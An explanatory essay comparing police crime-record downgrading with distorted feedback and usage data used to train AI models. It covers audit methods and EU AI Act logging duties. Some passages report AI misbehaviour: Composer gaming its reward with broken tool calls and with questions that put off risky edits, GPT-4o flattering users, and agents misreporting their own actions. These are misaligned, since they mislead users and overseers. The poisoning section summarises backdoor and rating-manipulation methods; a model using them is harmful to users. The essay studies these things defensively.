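This method needs fresh records from the version of the model in training. Cursor therefore released a new version to users, collected their responses and started the next round of training, all within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss.

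A programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. When Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent, it also measured whether the agent's edits stayed in the code. In one trial, that measure rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

Composer's training also produced a form of non-recording. An agent reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking questions to put off risky edits, since it was not penalised for code it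 hadn't written. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

A rule that removed some failures from the training data made the model produce more failures of that kind, even though no deployer had altered anything.

### The withdrawal of an over-flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

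OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the effect came from the ratings.

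OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests was designed to track sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such trials measured success partly by the same kind of rating used in training, so they were likely to share the bias of those ratings. Testing a model on downgraded crime reports has the same weakness. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

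The people who gave the ratings were probably sincere, and nobody was judging them by the results. The case is therefore good evidence that biased feedback can help spoil a widely used model, but not that an organisation can bias the feedback on purpose.

### Three ways a deployer could shape the data

Suppose the phone company's AI agent handles billing complaints, and staff close each case as resolved or failed. The manager who bought the system has promised the board that the agent will resolve 80% of cases. The manager can influence the data in three ways, which meet New York's four conditions (authorship, gain, use in training and no independent check) to different degrees.

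A company that deploys an AI agent can choose which records to log or share with the provider. Suppose the agent resolves 700 of 1,000 cases. If the company shares all 700 successes but only 100 of the 300 failures, the success rate in the shared records is 88% rather than 70%, and the provider has fewer examples of what the agent gets wrong. But the manager gains little, because the board looks at the company's own figures, not the provider's training data.

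Anthropic's sharing programme applies to every member of an organisation, so an administrator can't use it to share one team's sessions and withhold another's. Confidentiality probably distorts the data more than self-interest does. If hospitals and law firms rarely share their records, a model will learn less from their work, even though they aren't trying to hide failures.

**Changing how staff rate or close tasks** is the closest equivalent to downgrading. The manager might tell staff to mark a case as resolved unless the customer complains again within a day. The company writes the record and the manager benefits from it, but a model learns from that record only if the company shares its outcomes or trains a model itself. Repeat complaints after that day provide a partial check.

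Programmers could have a similar effect on a coding model if their employer judged them by how much AI-written code they accepted. Suppose they find only 20% of one kind of suggestion useful. Under Cursor's simplified reward, showing such a suggestion earns an average of −0.05, so the model learns to withhold it. If the programmers also accept one in ten of the useless suggestions and delete them afterwards, the acceptance rate rises to 28% and the average reward to +0.03. The model would then learn to show these suggestions, even though four in five are useless. Measuring whether accepted code stayed in place would reveal the problem.

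One company's staff would have little effect on a model that learns from 400 million requests a day. They would have much more influence over a version tailored to their employer, an option Jackson and colleagues were exploring for Composer.

If an AI agent wrongly disconnects a customer's line, the company that deployed it may prefer to fix the mistake without reporting it, to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity. The company controls the report and gains by not writing it. It is less likely that anyone trains a model on these reports. Even if no one does, an unreported failure can still matter, because the AI provider's engineers can't write a test for a problem they don't know about.

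| Condition | Choosing what to share | Changing ratings or outcomes | Not reporting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer writes the record | Usually not, but it decides whether to share it | Yes | Yes |
| The deployer gains | Usually little | Yes, if it rewards staff or managers for good results | Often |
| A model learns from the record | If the deployer opts in | If the deployer shares outcomes or trains its own model | Seldom directly |
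| No independent check exists | Sometimes, since the provider may hold the session | Sometimes, since customers may complain again | Sometimes, since victims may come forward |

The software can be another source of false records, as OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had misreported their own actions.

### Where the comparison with the police holds

The comparison with the police is strongest for events the provider can't see. The provider may be able to tell from its servers that the agent told a customer her bill was now correct, but not whether the bill was correct. To learn that, it depends on how the phone company closed the case, much as Patternizr's developers depended on an officer's valuation of a stolen laptop.

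The comparison with police records fails for the conversation itself. A police officer writes the narrative after the event and chooses the words, whereas a provider's servers record each message as it is sent. A manager can mark a bad conversation as a success but can't rewrite what the agent said, so a provider that stores the conversation with its rating can compare the two. A police model would have the same protection if it learned from recordings of 911 calls as well as from complaints.

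A deployer also has more reason to care about accuracy than the officers who downgraded thefts in 2009. Those officers did not yet have Patternizr, whereas a company that supplies false ratings may end up with a worse tool. This may not deter the manager, who gets credit for the figures immediately, while the damage is spread across all the provider's customers and may appear months later.

The provider's direct recording doesn't help when an organisation trains a model on its own records. A bank could build a fraud detector from cases that its investigators closed, and judge those investigators by how many cases they cleared. The bank would be both provider and deployer, as the NYPD was, and all four conditions could hold. New York's problem is most likely to recur in organisations like this, where it is also least visible to outsiders.

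### How little data can matter

Research on data poisoning shows that a very small number of records can sometimes change a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

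To create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, the researchers added training documents that each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

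The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model. Fine-tuning is more relevant to deployers because usage data often enters training after the first stage. The researchers taught a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

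Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch languages gradually weakened as the researchers continued training the model on clean text.

Later work suggests that 250 is not a universal threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, but the experiments did not include models as large as commercial ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity also depends on how far its training has progressed.

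Clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others.

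The researchers suggest this happens because the task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't learn from them which one goes with German. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the best explanation. They found a similar effect in a more worrying setting. Examples of a model gaming its tests had little effect alone, but mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the instructions resembled those in the poisoned examples.

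A provider that pools records from many deployers could create an effect by combining them, even if it had tested one company's records separately and found none. That company's records might carry a distinctive marker, such as its name in the agent's instructions, and the other companies' records would supply the contrast. Clarke and colleagues did not test customer records, but in their experiments the effect appeared mainly when the marker was present, so the deployer with the odd data would be the most exposed to it.

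If a provider trains a model on user ratings, an attacker can alter the model without access to the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could change what a model told all its users. The attacker prompts the model repeatedly until it happens to produce the desired falsehood, then gives that answer a thumbs-up. The method inserted invented facts and false financial news, and made the model more likely to write insecure code. A deployer's staff could do the same wherever a provider trains on their ratings.

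### Why plausible entries differ from planted ones

A planted trigger works partly because nothing else in the training data contradicts it. If a phrase appears in only 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, the model has no other evidence about the phrase. But a model trained on a billing case falsely marked "resolved" also sees thousands of accurate records of similar cases.

Suppose a provider has records of 100,000 billing cases, of which the agent resolved 70%. If a deployer marks 250 failures as successes, the recorded rate rises to 70.25%. Raising it to 75% would take 5,000 false entries. The poisoning results are therefore a poor guide to how many false entries would change a model. A small number could still do serious damage in a rare type of case. If only 500 cases involve a particular billing fault, 250 false entries could make half of their labels wrong.

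Plausible entries are also harder to remove. Some developers have a model rewrite training text before they use it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that such rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus.

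They then trained models on small amounts of this material. Without it, a model with 1.3 billion parameters ranked the favoured company higher in 52.5% of comparisons. The figure rose to 63.7% when the biased texts made up 0.001% of the training data, and to 71.5% when they made up 0.1%. The smallest amount therefore had more than half the effect of the largest.

Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift shrank to between 2 and 3 percentage points. This is reassuring about bias that enters in the first stage of training, but less so about ratings and task outcomes, because providers often use those in later stages, when less training remains to dilute them.

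An outsider who wants to get website comments into training data also faces several obstacles. Graf and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of pages have comments, that 72% of comments on those pages survive text extraction and that 5.5% of the resulting documents survive filtering. Together, these give a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. A deployer with a sharing agreement doesn't rely on a web crawler, although the provider may filter the deployer's records in other ways.

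*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that ordinary users have no incentive or duty to rate answers consistently. If many honest ratings are careless enough to look arbitrary, self-interested ones, such as generous ratings given on a manager's instruction, will be harder to notice.

### When many contributors act together

Researchers have also studied people who openly try to influence a model through their data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this work to data leverage, in which users treat their data as a bargaining tool. They might withhold it in a "data strike" or agree to all make the same change to it. Hardt and colleagues developed a formal theory of such efforts, known as algorithmic collective action. A group of delivery drivers could use these methods to resist an app that sets their pay.

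Groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments on text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success rate could drop from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was active. Deployers who try to push a model in different directions may therefore cancel out some of each other's influence.

Deployers' influence could add up if they all want the same thing, such as a high recorded success rate, even if they don't coordinate. New York's precinct commanders didn't have to agree with one another to downgrade thefts, because each faced the same kind of pressure.

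A data strike is hard to organise because everyone shares the benefit whether or not they take part, so people are tempted to leave the effort to others. Managers who inflate outcomes don't face this problem, because each benefits directly from their own false entries.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Several of its articles require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs or report failures.

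| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | A system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. |
| 15 | Developers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. Systems must also have protection against data poisoning. |
| 19 | Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. |
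| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, including data that deployers supply. |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner in the gravest cases. |

Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

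Automatic logging under Article 12 stops deployers from leaving out events that the system records itself. It helps less with outcomes, since a log may show that a bank's system rejected a loan but not whether the applicant would have repaid it. Article 26 relies on deployers to report their own serious incidents, which gives them the same conflict of interest as an employer who keeps an injury log. Less serious failures may never reach the authorities.

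Article 15 covers feedback loops and deliberate attacks on training data. Closing cases too generously doesn't fit easily into either category, because the distortion starts with staff, who aren't trying to damage the model.

Police forces are also partly exempt. Deployers' duty to monitor systems and providers' duty to collect performance data do not cover law enforcement agencies' sensitive operational data. A European police force with New York's problem might therefore be able to withhold some of the records that would reveal it.

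Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation came into force six days earlier. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a European trade association for leasing companies. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas with the 2027 date. A general coding assistant or a billing chatbot would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

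Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 belong to the chapter on high-risk systems, so the delay covers them. Articles 72 and 73 are in a separate chapter, and it is less clear whether their formal date has changed. But they also concern high-risk systems, so they may have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

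## How can altered records be detected?

Auditors can find a misclassified report by reading its narrative, provided the narrative is honest. To find crimes that nobody wrote up, they need a source that the police don't control. Statistical tests and trained models can cover far more reports than people can read, but they mainly show auditors where to look. A model trained on the department's own labels can also reproduce a widespread error instead of flagging it.

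### Reading a sample again

The simplest check is to draw reports at random, have an outsider classify the offence from each narrative, and compare the result with the recorded classification. New York's auditors and Washington's closed review unit made similar checks, but both belonged to the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department Assault-Related Crime Statistics Classification and Reporting Audit* (2014) came from outside the department. The office's staff, who included a lawyer and a former prosecutor, classified 383 of the 83,480 assault-related incidents recorded in 2012. They found 12 wrong codes, or 3.1%, and the police accepted all 12 findings.

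Most of the 12 errors were oversights. In one case, an officer had missed that a battery between former roommates counts as domestic. Only three errors moved an incident into or out of a category that the police had to report.

If auditors read *n* reports and find a share *p* wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 400 reports with 3% wrong, the margin is 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.3% and 4.7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many reports. Chicago's published range, 1.6% to 5.4%, is lopsided because an error rate can't fall below zero.

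The uncertainty is greater for serious crimes. Chicago's sample included 72 incidents that belonged in the state's count of aggravated assaults and batteries, and officers had misfiled three of them, about 4%. With so few cases, the true share could be from roughly 1% to 12%.

A citywide sample is also poor at finding one bad precinct. In a city with 80 precincts, a sample of 400 reports would include about five from each. If staff in one precinct misfiled a fifth of their reports, all five sampled from it would still be correct about a third of the time.

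Chicago's larger errors came after classification. Illinois counts one offence for each victim, but the police had counted one for each report. The 72 incidents had 95 victims, so the count was 24% too low. The police had also left out every aggravated attack on a protected person, such as a police officer, even when the use of a gun alone would have made it aggravated. This lowered the assault total by 5.7% and the battery total by 3.2%. The police later revised their totals for 2012 and 2013, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department Assault-Related Crime Statistics Classification and Reporting Follow-Up Inquiry* (2015). These counting errors would have affected a model trained on the published totals but not one trained on individual reports.

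Chicago's auditors did not test whether the narratives were true, so they would have passed a report whose narrative an officer had edited to match the code. Auditors who sample written reports also can't find a crime that no officer wrote up, so a department could turn away one in three victims and still get a perfect result.

Vague narratives also make a report's classification hard to check. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015) found that about 3% of the reports reviewed had too little detail to classify. The review counted these as minor offences, which gave the police the benefit of the doubt.

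### Choosing the riskiest reports

Auditors who suspect a problem can read the reports most likely to be wrong. They will find more errors than in a random sample, but they can't apply the resulting error rate to the whole department.

The New Orleans Office of Inspector General audited police robbery records for *A Performance Audit of the New Orleans Police Department's Uniform Crime Reporting* (2014). It examined all 30 forms the police supplied on which officers had changed how a case was recorded, and concluded that on 11 of them (37%) officers had wrongly moved a robbery to a "miscellaneous" heading. The police replied that they had failed to report only three of these as robberies, about 0.1% of the 2,187 robberies they had reported in the period.

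The police were right that 37% of the changed cases was a tiny share of all robberies, but their figure of 0.1% would be correct only if the 30 forms contained every error. Supervisors could change a case within 24 hours without filling in the form, and the audit did not sample those changes.

The New Orleans Office of Inspector General also audited rape cases and found that police had misclassified 41 of 90, or 46%. The auditors had chosen the 90 cases by risk, not at random as Associated Press (2014) reported, and warned that the result did not apply to all reported rapes. The inspector general said he had seen no evidence of intent, and the police disputed the findings.

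The New Orleans Office of Inspector General did a follow-up audit covering the last three months of 2015. According to SAKI TTA's *Reforming Sexual Assault Response in New Orleans*, a presentation from a training programme on sexual assault cases, police were by then classifying 99.4% of cases correctly under FBI rules.

### Records that the police don't control

In the New Orleans rape audit, auditors listened to 911 recordings as well as reading written reports, and they used dispatch records to find cases to which the rape squad had been sent. They could not start from every call first logged as a rape, because the dispatch system couldn't list calls by their original code. Police had recorded 20 of the 41 misclassified cases as miscellaneous, 14 as unfounded (meaning that no crime had occurred), and seven as sexual battery.

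Emergency calls can reveal crimes that officers never wrote up, but they also produce many false leads. After New Orleans began to report false alarms and prank calls as unfounded crimes, these made up 72% of all the serious crimes it reported in the first quarter of 2014. An automatic comparison of calls with crime reports would therefore flag thousands of legitimate differences. Auditors have to check a sample of the unfounded calls by hand rather than exclude them all, because the police decide which calls are unfounded and can hide real crimes among them.

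When a case leads to an arrest, court records can reveal that police downgraded the offence. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015) describes a woman who stabbed her boyfriend in the stomach with a six-inch kitchen knife. She was found guilty of assault with a deadly weapon, but the police database listed only a "simple assault".

For thefts, an insurance claim gives a second estimate of what the goods were worth. If the owner claimed $1,400 and the police report lists $900, an auditor has a reason to call the owner. The mismatch doesn't prove that the officer lied, since owners gain by exaggerating. Auditors can't make this comparison for many small thefts, because the victims have no insurance or don't claim.

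Hospital records and victim surveys can include crimes that nobody reported to the police, so they should show more crime than police figures do, even where every officer is honest. Chicago's auditors cited a national survey in which victims said that only 44% of violent crimes in 2012 had been reported. A gap between a survey and the police count is more suspicious if it widens after a new commander arrives, but the survey must cover enough people in that area to measure the change.

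### Bunching, shifts and bursts of edits

Officers who alter many records in the same way can leave a statistical trace. If they undervalue stolen goods to stay below New York's $1,000 line, there should be too many thefts just below it and too few just above. Suppose a department records these thefts:

| Recorded value | Thefts recorded | Expected from the neighbouring bands |
|---|---|---|
| $801–900 | 1,000 | – |
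| $901–1,000 | 1,200 | 933 |
| $1,001–1,100 | 600 | 867 |
| $1,101–1,200 | 800 | – |

About 270 thefts seem to have moved across the $1,000 limit for petit larceny. But values could also bunch there because people round to $1,000, which still counts as petit larceny, and because shops sell many goods for $999. An analyst would need to compare the bunching with that at other round numbers, or with values in a state that sets a different limit. The test would also miss cases where an officer undervalued the goods at $600 or recorded them as lost. When researchers applied a similar test to employers' injury rates, they found no bunching below the cut-off for inspection.

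Another sign of altered records is a shift between related offences. Chicago's auditors considered whether police were recording murders as manslaughter or reckless homicide. Of 6,260 homicides recorded between 2001 and June 2013, only 19 were in those lesser categories. Even if all 19 had been murders, the murder count would have been only 0.3% too low, so the auditors didn't investigate further. This quick test was sensible, but it couldn't detect murders that police had recorded as accidents.

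Tests for changes over time cannot detect an error that occurs at a steady rate. The Los Angeles inspector general's staff read 3,856 reports and estimated that about 9% of recorded simple assaults should have been classified as aggravated assaults, which involve a weapon, a serious injury or an intent to cause one. Because simple assaults are three to four times as common as aggravated ones, correcting these and some smaller errors would have raised the count of aggravated assaults by about 36%. The error rate did not differ significantly from year to year between 2008 and 2014, so such tests would have missed the problem.

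The same test could raise a false alarm when a department's record-keeping improves. After Los Angeles retrained its staff, it was on course to record 27% more aggravated assaults in 2015 than in 2014. When both years were corrected for misfiled cases, the projected rise was 13%.

Comparisons between cities can also suggest where to look. New Orleans's auditors chose to examine rape and robbery records because the recorded rates were 43% and 46% lower, respectively, than in 24 other high-crime cities. The 11 misfiled robberies they found were too few to explain the robbery gap. Either the city had fewer robberies for its level of crime, or most of the missing ones never reached the forms the auditors read.

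The timing of edits can also help reveal altered records. In the New Orleans rape audit, supervisors had left five reports unapproved for 236 to 1,085 days. They approved all five between August 29 and September 9, 2013, about three months after the audited period ended. They may have done so because an inspection was approaching, or they may have been clearing a backlog.

In a department with weekly CompStat meetings, an analyst could compare when staff entered downgrades and upgrades. If staff entered 40% of downgrades but only 15% of upgrades on the day before the meeting, a general rush to finish paperwork would not explain the difference. The test depends on a log that staff can't alter. New Orleans officers backdated two reports, and in Los Angeles many older reclassifications lacked the form that should have explained them.

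### The Los Angeles Times's classifier

In 2014 the Los Angeles Times reviewed a year of police records and found nearly 1,200 serious violent crimes that police had recorded as minor ones. Reporters then trained a model on the results. The Los Angeles Times' *How we reported this story* (2015) explains that the model learned which key words distinguished serious from minor assaults, then searched almost eight years of earlier records for misclassified reports.

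Reporters checked a random sample of nearly 2,400 minor crimes by hand. They found that 24% of the reports the model had flagged were correctly classified, so they reduced their estimate to about 14,000 misfiled assaults between 2005 and 2012. Correcting them would have raised the number of serious assaults by 16% and violent crime as a whole by 7%.

The Times excluded 84,000 reports, nearly a third of all minor assaults, because they had no narratives for the model to classify. If police had misfiled these at the same rate as the rest, the total number of misfiled reports would have been about 21,000 and the shortfall in serious assaults about 24%.

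Other checks in Los Angeles gave a range of results:

| Check | Period | Method | Increase in aggravated assaults after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, first review | Year to September 2013 | Review of police records | 14% |
| Los Angeles Times, second review | 2005–2012 | Trained model and hand-checked sample | 16% |
| Police audit | 2014 | Sample of reports | 23% |
| Inspector general | 2008–2014 | Staff read a sample of reports | 36% |

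The inspector general's figure would be about 30% after subtracting simple assaults that police had wrongly recorded as aggravated. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from differing definitions. More than a quarter of the errors the inspector general counted involved someone brandishing a weapon, which the department had generally treated as a minor offence until 2015.

Police leaders accepted that the department had made errors, which Assistant Chief Michel Moore said could damage public trust. The department set up a team of detectives to retrain staff and check reports. The police pointed out that a constant error rate would not change the trend in crime, and the Times's own analysis supported this.

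Neither the model nor the hand check could show why the errors happened. Some officers told the Times that pressure to meet crime targets could lead to manipulation. The inspector general blamed several causes, including department-wide misconceptions about what counts as aggravated assault and conflicts between California law and the FBI's categories. For instance, the computer had no code for "felony battery", so clerks often entered the code for ordinary battery, which counted as simple assault.

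The inspector general also used a simpler method that needed no training. Staff searched for reports of minor offences whose other fields suggested a serious one, such as a simple assault with the code for "Cut/Stabbed". This produced about 2,500 suspicious reports a year, and the police adopted the search for their own checks. The search works when a clerk enters the wrong offence and leaves the other details alone, but someone who wanted to hide a stabbing could also leave out the code.

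### Ranking organisations by how much they game

A classifier like the Times's flags suspicious reports. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) instead tried to find the organisations most willing to exaggerate. Their main example is an insurer that reports diagnoses to Medicare. In their model, the insurer weighs the extra payment from a higher diagnosis rate against the drawbacks of exaggerating, such as the risk of a penalty. A number called λ (lambda) measures how strongly those drawbacks deter the insurer, so insurers with a low λ exaggerate more.

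An auditor can't calculate how much an insurer has exaggerated (λ) from the reported rate without also knowing how many members are really ill. In one example, 5% of insurer A's members have a condition and A reports 10%, while 12% of insurer B's members have it and B reports about 14%. An auditor who picked the higher reported rate would investigate B, although A exaggerated three times as much.

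Chang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an auditor can still rank the insurers by how willing they are to exaggerate. The auditor trains a model on how each insurer codes different kinds of patient, then uses it to predict what A and B would each have reported for the same patients. The insurer with the higher predicted rate is ranked as more willing to exaggerate.

They tested this on artificial data with 20 organisations, whose true λ they had set. When the organisations served very different populations, auditing the seven top-ranked organisations caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. A standard anomaly detector, which looks for unusual records, caught 52%, and seven random audits would catch about 35%. Anomaly detectors do badly when exaggeration is common or slight, because the altered records don't look unusual. But when the populations were alike,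 the new method did no better than the anomaly detector.

The test on real Medicare data is much weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues used claims for 37,893 people, treated each state as one organisation, and ranked the states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they compared theirs with 104 facts about each state's health system. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher, as one might expect if profit encourages exaggeration. But the strongest of these correlations was 0.29, with a *p*-value of 0.036. Chance alone would typically produce about four *p*-values that low in 104 comparisons.

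The method also assumes that exaggeration explains every difference between organisations treating similar patients, so a state whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would appear to be exaggerating. It treats the other data about each patient as accurate, but in the Medicare test these included the previous year's diagnoses, which providers could also have exaggerated. A ranking of precincts would have the same weakness if officers had edited the narratives used to decide which thefts were similar. Some organisation will also rank first even if all of them are honest.

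### Rereading reports with language models

Language models can now read far more reports than the Times's reporters could. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used a model to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 Texas police reports on road crashes. Against 2,416 human judgments, the model achieved an F1 score of 0.908, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. It appeared less accurate when the researchers compared it with the officers' own codes. That comparison understated how well the model followed the narratives by a median of 0.26 on kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A developer who tested the model only against official codes would have blamed it for many disagreements caused by the records.

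In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained models on 41,332 police stops that lawyers had already assessed. The best model identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy, and reached 95% on the 85% of cases where it was most confident.

Other projects suggest practical limits on using language models to read police records. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) used Kentucky crash reports and tested only models that could run on local computers, because police narratives often contain names and licence numbers. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a small model to British police logs to find signs of problems such as mental illness or homelessness. The model could reliably rule out logs with no such signs only when the researchers combined repeated runs. Their estimates also needed human review and a statistical correction.

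None of these four projects looked for downgraded crimes, which may be much rarer than what they did look for. Suppose police have misfiled 300 of 10,000 reports, and a model correctly classifies 90% of both the misfiled reports and the correct ones. It will flag 270 misfiled reports and 970 correct ones, so nearly four in five flags will be wrong. People would still have to read 1,240 reports, instead of all 10,000.

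### When the detector's own labels were altered

A department could build a detector without paying anyone to label reports by training a model to predict the recorded offence from the narrative, then flagging each report where the prediction and the record disagree. This can work if errors are rare and scattered. For example, if officers record nearly all knife attacks as aggravated assaults, the model will flag the few recorded as simple assaults.

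If an error is common, a detector trained on the records can learn to treat it as correct. Between 2008 and 2014, Los Angeles police recorded only about 20% of assaults involving choking as aggravated, generally those in which the victim lost consciousness. The FBI's guidance was broader and could include cases in which the victim had struggled to breathe. A model trained on the police labels would learn that choking usually means a simple assault. It would miss many of the misfiled reports, and might flag an officer who had correctly recorded a choking as aggravated.

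Labels from outside the department avoid this mistake. The Times trained its model on labels from its own review, and Abrams and Choi used lawyers' assessments. But if an officer has rewritten a robbery as an argument over a lost phone, a lawyer who sees only the report will label it as an argument too.

Cases that investigators have confirmed as falsified would give a detector more reliable training labels, but only for the kinds of falsification that investigators know how to catch. If they found most of these cases by comparing codes with narratives, the detector would learn to recognise records in which officers changed the code but not the narrative, and would have few examples of records in which they changed both.

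## What can a developer do with records it cannot fully trust?

A developer can correct altered records if it can check some of them independently and learn how the errors differ from place to place. Without such a check, it can press for better record-keeping, use the records only where the errors matter little, or leave them out. Some learning methods remove the incentive to lie, but they work on people who want to influence the model, and New York's officers altered records for other reasons.

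### Who classifies, and who can edit

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General produced the most thorough recent plan for fixing police records, and Washington's police accepted its five recommendations in July 2026.

| Recommendation | What the police had done or promised |
|---|---|
| Create a permanent, independent unit to review crime reports | Begun setting up an Office of Data Integrity and Analytics, due to be fully running by the new year |
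| Control who can change records | Removed inactive accounts and restricted editing in April 2026, but had no permanent system yet |
| Update the rules on classification and record-keeping | Begun rewriting the main order on crime reports |
| Regularly assess the risk of inaccurate crime data | Promised daily audits by the new office, and a yearly audit of its work |
| Check every year that policies are accurate | Promised an annual report on policies that need changing |

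The first recommendation matters most, because a reviewer who isn't accountable for a district's crime count gains nothing by classifying a crime as a lesser offence. It requires dedicated staff, who will take a four-day or two-week training course. The new office will be independent of the districts, but it is part of the police chief's executive office, and the chief is accountable for the whole city's figures. This limits the office's independence, as it did for New York's auditors.

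The police declined only one element, a comparison of emergency calls with crime reports. They said it would not be "practical or useful", because operators' labels often change once an officer investigates. The inspectors replied that they didn't regard a changed label as an error and wanted a periodic check for calls missing from the crime reports. The inspectors have the better argument. Most mismatches will have innocent explanations, but the unit could phone a random sample of callers whose calls produced no report.

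Restricting who can edit a report can be difficult. Washington's staff needed edit access to correct data for the FBI, and the company behind the records system could not quickly add approvals and notifications for edits. The restriction also doesn't prevent an officer from entering a false value when first writing the report.

Keeping the first version of each record and every edit is comparatively easy, and it lets a developer train one model on the first versions and another on the final ones. Neither version is always right, since an honest correction and a downgrade can look the same, so the developer can send the cases where the models' predictions differ to someone who can contact the victims. Washington's system already logged edits, but nobody had the job of reading the log.

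The inspectors also found that police employees had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously. This is a serious gap because much of the best evidence of manipulation in New York came from insiders.

### Do AI-drafted reports reduce discretion?

Police forces have begun to use software that writes the first draft of a report. The best-known product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. According to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and the officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether anyone was arrested. A language model then follows Axon's instructions to write a narrative from the transcript and those entries. The officer edits the draft and confirms that it is accurate.

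Software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio could reduce an officer's discretion. If a victim says on camera that her laptop cost $1,400, the figure may appear in the draft, and an officer who wants to record $900 has to change it. But the officer chooses the crime type and severity before the software writes anything, and that choice could influence the draft. The officer can also affect the transcript. The software works from the audio alone, so officers are encouraged to describe the scene aloud as they go, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office. Anything nobody mentions is missing from the draft.

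Comparing the draft with the final report would show what the officer changed, but EFF, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not save its drafts. An Axon product manager told police that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", explaining that the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". The software's logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the confirmation, but not which words the officer had changed. In that form, Draft One did more to hide officers' discretion than to reduce it, because nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the software had written a false statement.

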